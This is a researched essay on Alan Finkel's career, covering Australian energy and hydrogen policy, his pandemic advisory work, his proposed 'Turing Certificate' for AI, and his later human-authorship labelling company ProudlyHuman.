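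The Energy Security Board, which the ministers had set up on the panel's recommendation, developed the guarantee. In a statement issued the same day, Finkel welcomed the government's decision to seek the board's advice (Finkel 2017, *Statement*). The guarantee lasted ten months. Scott Morrison abandoned it after replacing Turnbull in August 2018, according to The Conversation's *A short history of Australia's climate response*.

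The figure of 49 out of 50 is a poor guide to what happened to the review, because the engineering and planning advice largely survived but the policy meant to guide investment did not. The Clean Energy Target was only one part of a recommendation that also called for an agreed emissions path and three years' notice of closures. In 2018 the notice period became a market rule, and the market operator published its first system-wide grid plan, which the panel had also recommended. RenewEconomy's *Turnbull's new energy target*, citing the *Guardian*, reported that a draft from Frydenberg's office had removed the emissions path.

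Finkel wrote in the report's preface that the test of success would be whether, within three years, the public took electricity for granted and stopped discussing it, but three years later he was in a public argument about gas.

### Hydrogen

The 2017 review placed hydrogen among the technologies for the longer term. Finkel and colleagues noted that existing gas networks could carry about 10 per cent hydrogen without new pipes or burners, but that this would cut emissions only a little. If the 10 per cent is by volume, hydrogen would supply only about 3 per cent of the energy, because it holds roughly a third as much energy per cubic metre as natural gas.

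In 2018 Finkel led a briefing paper for the energy ministers, *Hydrogen for Australia's Future*, which made the case for exporting hydrogen. Japan and South Korea import most of their energy and were planning to use hydrogen. Australia had sun, wind, open land and long experience of exporting fuel. The ministers backed the idea unanimously, and Finkel led the work on *Australia's National Hydrogen Strategy*, which they adopted in November 2019. One of its measures of success was for Australia to be among the top three exporters of hydrogen to Asia by 2030.

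The strategy counted hydrogen as clean if producers made it by splitting water with renewable electricity, or if they made it from coal or gas and captured and stored a substantial share of the carbon dioxide. Including both methods kept the coal and gas states in the agreement. It also meant that "clean" hydrogen could still have significant emissions, depending on how much carbon dioxide a plant captured and how much methane escaped during extraction.

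Cost was the main obstacle to clean hydrogen. In 2020 the government set a goal of producing it for less than A$2 a kilogram. Splitting water takes roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen, so at A$40 per MWh the electricity alone would cost A$2, leaving nothing for equipment. The 2017 review had cited a new wind farm's contract at just under A$60 per MWh as a sign of how fast costs were falling, but at that price the electricity would cost nearly A$3 per kilogram.

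Developers ran into this problem when they were close to committing money. In February 2025 South Australia shelved its planned hydrogen plant near Whyalla, and Queensland declined to put more money into a large export project near Gladstone. In July the mining company Fortescue abandoned a smaller Gladstone project, and BP withdrew from a proposed renewable energy and hydrogen hub in Western Australia. None of the export-scale projects was operating in 2025, five years before the strategy's target date.

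Parliament continued federal support by legislating a tax credit of A$2 per kilogram for renewable hydrogen produced from July 2027. The credit equals the price at which the government had once hoped to produce the fuel, which indicates how far costs have remained above that level.

### The technology roadmap and the dispute over gas

The A$2 goal came from the *First Low Emissions Technology Statement* (September 2020), the main product of the government's technology investment roadmap. Finkel chaired the panel that advised the minister on it. The statement set cost goals for five groups of technologies:

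- clean hydrogen at under A$2 a kilogram
- stored electricity, to back up wind and solar, at under A$100 per MWh
- low-emissions steel at under A$900 a tonne and aluminium at under A$2,700
- compressing, transporting and storing carbon dioxide at under A$20 a tonne
- measuring the carbon in soil at under A$3 per hectare a year

If a clean technology becomes cheaper than the one it replaces, companies will adopt it without a carbon price or a target. This made setting cost goals acceptable to a government that had abandoned both. But a cost goal does not require anyone to cut emissions, and if the technology stays expensive, nothing else in the plan makes up for the missing cuts.

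Finkel's support for gas was more contentious. The 2017 review had already said that the market would probably need more flexible gas generation in the short to medium term. Wind and solar output varies, batteries were still an expensive way to cover long gaps, and gas turbines can start quickly and cost little to keep idle. The review cited estimates by the power company AGL that, at a gas price of A$8 per gigajoule, a new wind farm with gas backup was cheaper than a new combined-cycle gas plant.

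The climate case for gas depends on how often the plant runs. Suppose wind and solar supply 80 per cent of the electricity and open-cycle gas turbines, the type generally used for backup, supply the rest. At the review's figure of 620 kilograms per MWh for these turbines, the mix emits 124. Combined-cycle gas running all the time emits 370, and conventional black coal 940. Using gas to fill gaps in wind and solar supply therefore makes a very low-emission system possible, but simply replacing coal with gas leaves emissions far above zero.

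Twenty-five Australian scientists wrote an open letter to Finkel in August 2020, arguing that his support for gas as a transitional fuel was inconsistent with the Paris Agreement's limits on warming. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks from wells and pipelines. The figures of 124 and 370 kilograms exclude those leaks because they cover only emissions from operating the power stations. New gas fields and pipelines can also last for decades, which gives their owners a reason to keep using them.

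Finkel defended his position by saying he wanted gas as a backup that would let wind and solar replace coal sooner, until storage could take over. On that narrow point, he and the scientists were closer than the letter suggested. But he set no firm limit on how much gas to burn or when to stop, so his argument could support a much larger industry than he described. The scientists had good reason to worry about how politicians would use it. Within weeks, the government announced a "gas-fired recovery" from the pandemic, including plans to open new gas fields.

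Finkel published the Quarterly Essay *Getting to Zero* (2021) soon after leaving office. In it, he argued for running as much of the economy as possible on clean electricity, with hydrogen for uses that are hard to electrify and gas as a diminishing backup.

By then he was the government's Special Adviser on low-emissions technologies. His task was to negotiate agreements with the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to support demonstration projects. Under the German agreement, Australia offered up to A$50 million and Germany up to €50 million for joint hydrogen projects. Governments could use such agreements to share the cost of a first plant, but not to guarantee buyers for what later plants produced.

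In July 2022 Finkel chaired an expert panel at a forum in Sydney on clean-energy supply chains, also the subject of his book *Powering Up* (2023). His earlier essay was mostly about which technologies could replace fossil fuels. The book traces the materials those technologies need from mines through refining and manufacturing to finished equipment. Finkel sees an opportunity for Australia to supply minerals and process more of them at home. This part of his argument has held up better since because it doesn't depend on exporting hydrogen.

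### The pandemic

Early in 2020 the government feared that COVID-19 would fill intensive care units faster than hospitals could find ventilators. Manufacturers abroad had more orders than they could meet. Finkel led a strategy to secure enough machines, drawing on local industry. In April the government ordered 5,500 from ResMed, a maker of breathing equipment, most of them for less severe cases that do not need a tube in the windpipe. A consortium led by Grey Innovation, a Melbourne engineering company, agreed to build 2,000 more. Border closures and lockdowns kept infections low, and the surge did not arrive that year. The low demand does not show that ordering the ventilators was a mistake, because they were meant as insurance.

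Ministers also needed answers faster than researchers normally supply them. Finkel chaired the Rapid Research Information Forum, which brought together the learned academies, universities and other research bodies. When a minister sent him a specific question, the Australian Academy of Science, which ran the process, found specialists through the member organisations to draft a short summary of the evidence. Other experts reviewed the draft, and Finkel sent the finished brief to the minister before the forum published it.

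Early on, the education minister asked the forum how learning at home would affect school students. The forum replied in a brief that most children would probably cope with a short period online, but disadvantaged children risked falling further behind. The forum could report quickly because it summarised existing research instead of commissioning more. Because the virus was new, that research was often limited, and a brief could be out of date within weeks.

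Finkel's last large task as Chief Scientist was to review contact tracing for the National Cabinet, the forum of the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders. The review followed a second wave of infections in Victoria that had overwhelmed the state's tracers. Completed in November 2020, it treated tracing as a series of steps from a person's test to the quarantine of everyone they might have infected. A delay at any step gives the virus time to spread, so fast laboratory results are little help if tracers then wait days for a phone number. The review called for fully digital systems and an electronic exchange for states to quickly share information about cases and contacts.

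## Artificial intelligence in the Chief Scientist's work and after

Finkel wrote about AI before he became Chief Scientist, in a 2014 column for *Cosmos* titled "Doomsday or boomsday?" and a 2015 paper on the future of work. During his five years in office, he discussed it mostly in speeches. In the foreword to a collection that the Office of Australia's Chief Scientist (2020) published, he called speeches his "chief means of communication" in that period.

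At a conference in 2017, Finkel asked the audience to picture society's rules as a spectrum, and he kept using the image for years. Writing for the World Economic Forum, Finkel (2018) put manners at one end and treaties against weapons of mass destruction at the other, with workplace rules, parking fines and criminal law in between. He thought AI would need a similar range of rules. Medical devices already had regulators, though few had written their rules with AI in mind. He worried more about the mild end, where nobody had defined good behaviour for a social media company using AI.

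He opposed a ban. He argued that other countries would carry on and that a ban would only discourage research at Australia's universities and CSIRO, where he most wanted it to happen. He also thought leaving AI unregulated was the fastest way to end up with a ban.

### What the government asked for

The main formal work on AI to come through Finkel's office was a study by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which brings together the country's academies of science, engineering, humanities and social sciences. Accounts of who commissioned it differ slightly. *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019) names both the National Science and Technology Council and the Chief Scientist. At the launch, Finkel named only the Council (Cranenburgh, 2019, *New report asks what kind of relationship Australians want with AI*). The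 most precise account is in ACOLA's submission to the government (ACOLA, 2019), which says the Council commissioned the study through Finkel. He was the Council's executive officer, so the three accounts are consistent. The Australian Research Council and two government departments, including the Prime Minister's, supported the project.

Walsh and colleagues concluded that existing law on human rights, privacy and data security could govern much of the use of AI, and that governments should change it only where necessary. They added that competition law might need updating to deal with companies that monopolise data. They also suggested an independently led body to guide how Australia develops and uses AI, comparing it to the regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications. Finkel, who had helped to commission the report, later called it the best of its kind he had seen.

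The Australian Human Rights Commission, which is independent of the government, also worked on AI through a three-year project on human rights and technology. Finkel sat on the project's advisory committee from the start. The AI certification scheme he promoted from 2018 was his own idea.

The Council continued its advisory role under Finkel's successor, Cathy Foley. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the science minister asked it for urgent advice on generative AI. The learned academies again supplied the experts, who wrote their report in weeks.

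### The Turing Certificate

In May 2018 Finkel spoke in Sydney to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy research group with many business members. He proposed a trustmark called the Turing Certificate, a label that a product could carry once its maker had met a published standard. He named it after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. A week or so before the speech, Google had shown an AI booking a haircut by telephone in a human-sounding voice.

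Finkel (2018), in a version of the speech for The Conversation, argued that people cannot vet every AI they meet, and that few read the terms and conditions before clicking "Accept". A label would spare them the need for expert knowledge. Together with CEDA's *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI*, the article gives this outline:

1. A company that develops AI volunteers for certification.
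2. Independent auditors examine its product and its business processes against a published standard.
3. If both pass, the company may display the Turing Stamp.
4. The auditors keep checking that it complies.
5. Customers look for the stamp and, Finkel hoped, pay enough extra to cover the cost of certification.

Finkel wanted auditors to examine the company as well as the product because software changes after the sale. He wrote that a washing machine will be the same in five years, but an app may be radically different in five weeks. So a customer has to trust whoever writes the updates and stores the data.

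Finkel expected governments to be the most influential customers. Agencies were already using AI to recruit staff and were considering it for decisions and services, so their contracts would be valuable. If the government demanded a certificate, he told the audience, "it would send a very powerful signal", according to Government News' *Government should lead AI certification*. The scheme would remain voluntary in law, but companies that wanted government work would have little choice but to get certified.

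Computer Weekly's *Australia's chief scientist calls for AI regulations* noted that Finkel gave no details of what the auditors would test or how the scheme would run. The article also cites a 2018 study of facial analysis software, in which error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. If one product had both error rates and an auditor tested it on a sample that was 95 per cent lighter-skinned men and 5 per cent darker-skinned women, the overall error would be only 2.5 per cent. Whether the product passed would depend on whether the standard limited the average error or the error for each group, a decision that Finkel left open.

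### Coffee, factories and brain implants

Finkel compared the stamp to the Fairtrade label on coffee. Shoppers cannot see how a grower lives, so an outside body checks the supply chain and the label lets them pay for better treatment. AI has the same problem of hidden information, but its standard is harder to write because ethical conduct by a chatbot cannot be set as a number, as a minimum price for coffee can.

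ISO 9000, his second model, is a family of international standards for managing quality. Auditors check that a company has sound procedures and follows them, from design through production to maintenance. Finkel had encountered these standards at Axon Instruments when the company developed an electrical device for surgeons to insert into the brain. He expected them to be frustrating, but found that they gave him a framework for building a competitive company, and Axon applied the same practices to its non-medical products. He concluded that "true quality is achieved by design", and that testing finished goods and rejecting the bad ones comes too late.

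Axon's experience supports a voluntary scheme less strongly than Finkel suggested. The company adopted the standards when it expanded into medical devices, which had to satisfy regulators, and only then applied them to products that did not need them. Finkel acknowledged that manufacturing standards were mandatory and enforceable. He thought the same approach would be cumbersome for AI, because a factory is easy to see and inspect while software developers can work anywhere.

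Another difference is that engineers specify how an amplifier will behave and then build it, whereas much of a modern AI model's behaviour emerges from training on data. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, warned that powerful models were "doing things their creators never intended" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). Even a well-run company can produce such a model, so an audit of its procedures would have to be combined with extensive testing of the finished model.

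### Limits and companion rules

In *AI*, a speech to public servants and academics, Finkel (2020) said the certificate was suitable only for low-risk consumer technologies. He did not expect a voluntary label to restrain criminals or rogue states. The restriction to low-risk consumer technologies is hard to reconcile with his earlier hopes for government purchasing, because software that helps an agency choose staff or decide who receives a service does not fit that description. A stamp designed for digital assistants would be a poor test of such software.

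For decisions about people's rights he had another rule, borrowed from Michael Pezzullo, then head of the Department of Home Affairs. Pezzullo's "Golden Rule" was that if an AI system takes away someone's right or entitlement, it must be possible to trace the decision to an accountable human. Finkel added that people should always be able to appeal to a human against an AI's decision.

The right of appeal matters because accountability alone can come too late. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, government computers calculated supposed welfare debts by averaging people's annual incomes. The government conceded in 2019 that this was unlawful. The software was simple and did not involve AI. Ministers and officials had approved its use, so there were people to hold responsible, but the government had demanded repayment of many debts without properly checking them.

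Finkel's other companion rule was that every AI should have an off switch. That is simple for a household robot, but many AI services run on a company's servers, where only the company can switch them off.

Finkel also had privacy concerns about those servers. In early 2020 he helped launch the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics, where Haymet (2026) recalled that he urged careful reflection on human rights. Finkel proposed there "AI on my device, not in the cloud". He expected phones to become powerful enough to interpret their owners' questions themselves and then fetch answers from the cloud anonymously. This would reduce what companies learn about a person, although a detailed enough question can identify whoever asked it.

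### The union and the philosopher

The Transport Workers Union criticised the certificate in July 2018. Its national secretary, Tony Sheldon, said voluntary certification would fail to protect people and that profit-driven entrepreneurs should not write the rules for "who dies in a car crash". Technology Decisions' *AI dangerous if not properly regulated* (2018) reported that the union also cited the death of a woman hit by an Uber driverless car in Arizona that year, and Uber's year-long silence about the theft of 57 million customers' data.

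iTnews' *Chief Scientist's 'Turing stamp' for AI blasted* set the criticism beside Finkel's insistence in May that voluntary "does not mean self-certification". Companies would choose whether to apply, but outsiders would judge them. He had made that statement before the union's attack, and it answers only the charge that entrepreneurs would write their own rules. On cars, his 2020 speech was clearer, since it left them to existing regulators. The union had attacked a broader scheme than the one he proposed, but the misunderstanding was partly his doing: his 2018 articles began by asking what it would take to trust AI to drive a car or read a brain scan.

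Sheldon's basic complaint still holds. A voluntary scheme attracts companies that expect to pass, and a company that profits from misusing data can stay out. The scheme would affect such a company only if large numbers of customers avoided products without the stamp, and in 2018 no one knew whether they would.

Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, raised a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that Finkel had conflated two notions of AI. Psychological AI would be a machine that really thinks, because it has the kind of computational systems that give people their abilities. Stoljar considered this extremely remote, so he thought the moral questions it raises were new but not pressing. Technological AI only mimics what people do. In his view, it raises pressing questions about jobs, inequality and war, but people have faced similar ones with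 earlier machines.

Stoljar thought the certificate was aimed at technological AI, though Finkel's language suggested the psychological kind. Finkel had spoken of "human intelligence without the blood, tissue, and goo" and of trusting AI as people trust each other. Stoljar replied that if machines merely mimic intelligence, trust properly applies to the people who make and use them. He still accepted that a certificate might help.

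Finkel does not appear to have answered him, but the proposal contains part of an answer, because it would have certified the developer as well as the product. Stoljar's sharp division has also become harder to apply, because a model that does not think as people do can still act in ways its makers neither intended nor foresaw, and when it does, trusting the makers is not enough.

### What Australia did instead

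No government is known to have adopted the Turing Certificate. Finkel discussed it with Standards Australia, the national standards body, and said in 2020 that "some tentative steps in the right direction" had followed. The closest equivalent is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO/IEC 42001, which since the end of 2023 has allowed outside auditors to certify how an organisation manages AI. It covers Finkel's test of the company but not his test of the product, and few consumers are likely to know of it.

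Australia published voluntary ethics principles in 2019. In 2024 the Labor government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. Under that plan, the government set up an AI Safety Institute. Weatherall reported that Charlton described it as "a national testing capability". Government testers can examine dangerous abilities that a consumer label would miss, but they do not give shoppers a certification mark.

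Finkel was right that the government would become an important customer. According to Inside Story, the public service now has a service-wide licence for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a chief AI officer in every department. Finkel wanted the government to use its purchasing power to demand a certificate, but that has not happened.

### ProudlyHuman

In 2018 Finkel worried that distrust might lead consumers to demand an "AI-free internet", just as some had asked for "chemical-free water". Seven years later he co-founded ProudlyHuman, a company that labels books, podcasts and other works as free of AI authorship. The two positions are compatible, since a label lets people avoid AI without banning it for everyone else. But the purpose of certification had changed from helping people trust AI, as the Turing Stamp was meant to do, to helping them find work made without it.

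Creators apply to ProudlyHuman (also written Proudly Human), which carries out what ACU's *Australia's former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity* calls a "strict and rigorous forensic study" of the work. Work that passes may carry the ProudlyHuman mark. The company distinguishes acceptable AI assistance from AI that replaces the author. In a press release, Proudly Human (2026) compared its mark to organic and fair-trade labels. Unlike the auditors in Finkel's earlier proposal, the company both sets the standard and judges the applicants.

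By April 2026 it had certified its first journalist, the *Guardian Australia* columnist Peter Lewis, and its first publisher, Quibble. Lewis was a regular panellist on the podcast where Finkel had explained the venture in March (Per Capita, *Trust Mark with Alan Finkel*, 2026). On 22 April the company announced that it had certified everything produced by Manager Tools, a management training business, including three podcasts. If the certification covers future episodes, the company is vouching for something that will change, which is the problem Finkel had identified with apps.

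Its most prominent certification came in July, for *Maps of Hope*, a collection from Australian Catholic University (ACU) of Pope Leo XIV's early speeches and messages on education and AI. Finkel said the Pope's texts, a cardinal's foreword, the vice-chancellor's introduction and two academic contributions had all come through as clearly human-authored. That finding concerns whether people wrote the words, not which people, so a ghostwritten book could also pass.

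The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, takes a different approach, in which authors register each book and sign a licence declaring that it contains no more than a minimal amount of AI-generated text. The scheme began in January 2025 for members only and later opened to other authors and publishers, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. Non-members pay US$10 a title, according to the Guild's *Human Authored Certification*. In a reply published in Jane Friedman's *My concerns about the Authors Guild Human Authored certification*, the Guild said it also verified non-members' identities and limited how many books one person could certify in a year.

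These measures make large-scale fraud inconvenient, and a false declaration breaks the licence, but they can't be used to tell whether a particular author is being truthful. A third scheme, Authortegrity, planned to analyse the text with AI, followed by a human check, according to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, which was published before the scheme launched.

| Scheme | Main evidence | AI use allowed |
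|---|---|---|
| ProudlyHuman | The company's examination of the work | Assistance, but not replacement of the author |
| Authors Guild | The author's signed declaration | Spelling and grammar checks, research, a trifling amount of text |
| Authortegrity, as planned | AI analysis, then a human check | Up to half of the content |

The label "human-authored" could therefore mean very different things on two books. Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?* counted at least 12 competing labels and questioned the checks behind some of them, including ProudlyHuman's.

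### How far anyone can check

No one can tell for certain from a finished text how it was written. Detection software looks for statistical patterns that are more common in AI writing, but a person can edit them out, and some people naturally write in a similar style. Detectors have improved since 2023, when OpenAI withdrew one that had identified only 26 per cent of AI-written text in the company's own tests. Drafts and interviews can add evidence and make cheating more laborious, but a determined cheat can copy out an AI's text by hand and prepare for questions about it.

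A label's reliability also depends on who applies for it. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of works that break the rules and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 applicants have cheated, 20 of them pass along with 882 honest authors, so about 2 per cent of the certified works are false. If 500 have cheated, the same check passes 100 of them along with 490 honest authors, and about 17 per cent are false. A mark that becomes valuable will attract more cheats, so early success with willing, well-known applicants is weak evidence of how it will perform later.

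ProudlyHuman's examination could catch some false claims of human authorship that a signed declaration would not, so for now its mark is better evidence than an author's word, though it isn't proof. The number it would catch is unknown without published error rates, which would ideally come from a trial in which outsiders submit works whose origins only they know.

### Finkel on AI in 2026

Finkel's public statements have shifted in the same way, from trusting AI to protecting people from it. As Chief Scientist, he opened a speech on creativity by asking "Can machines create?" and then asked whether people were creative enough to respond (Finkel, 2019). In The Bookseller's *Proudly Human founder*, he warned that AI offers "no economic benefits for the arts". This claim is too broad, because artists who use AI to finish routine work faster may benefit, even if others lose commissions to it.

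He is still fond of science fiction. The 2020 speech borrowed its opening from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Proudly Human (2026) published "Dr Alan Finkel's Three Laws of AI" in June. Its title echoes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and its stated aim is to keep AI lawful, accountable and in the service of humanity. In August 2026 he wrote about science fiction in the *Guardian*.

At the Melbourne launch of *Maps of Hope* in August, Finkel said that everyone has "a fundamental right" to know whether a person or an AI created the music, book or video they are about to consume. He added that all responsible creators should be willing to prove that their work is human. He has a commercial interest in this because his company's business is based on such proof, but the argument for informed choice does not depend on who makes it.

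It is more doubtful that human creators should have to prove their work is human-made. The Authors Guild agrees that books with significant AI-generated content should be labelled, and offers its own mark in the meantime. As long as certification is voluntary, most human work will go without it, and audiences will be unable to conclude anything from a missing label. If they start to treat unlabelled work as suspect anyway, writers who have never used AI will have to apply for certification to be believed.
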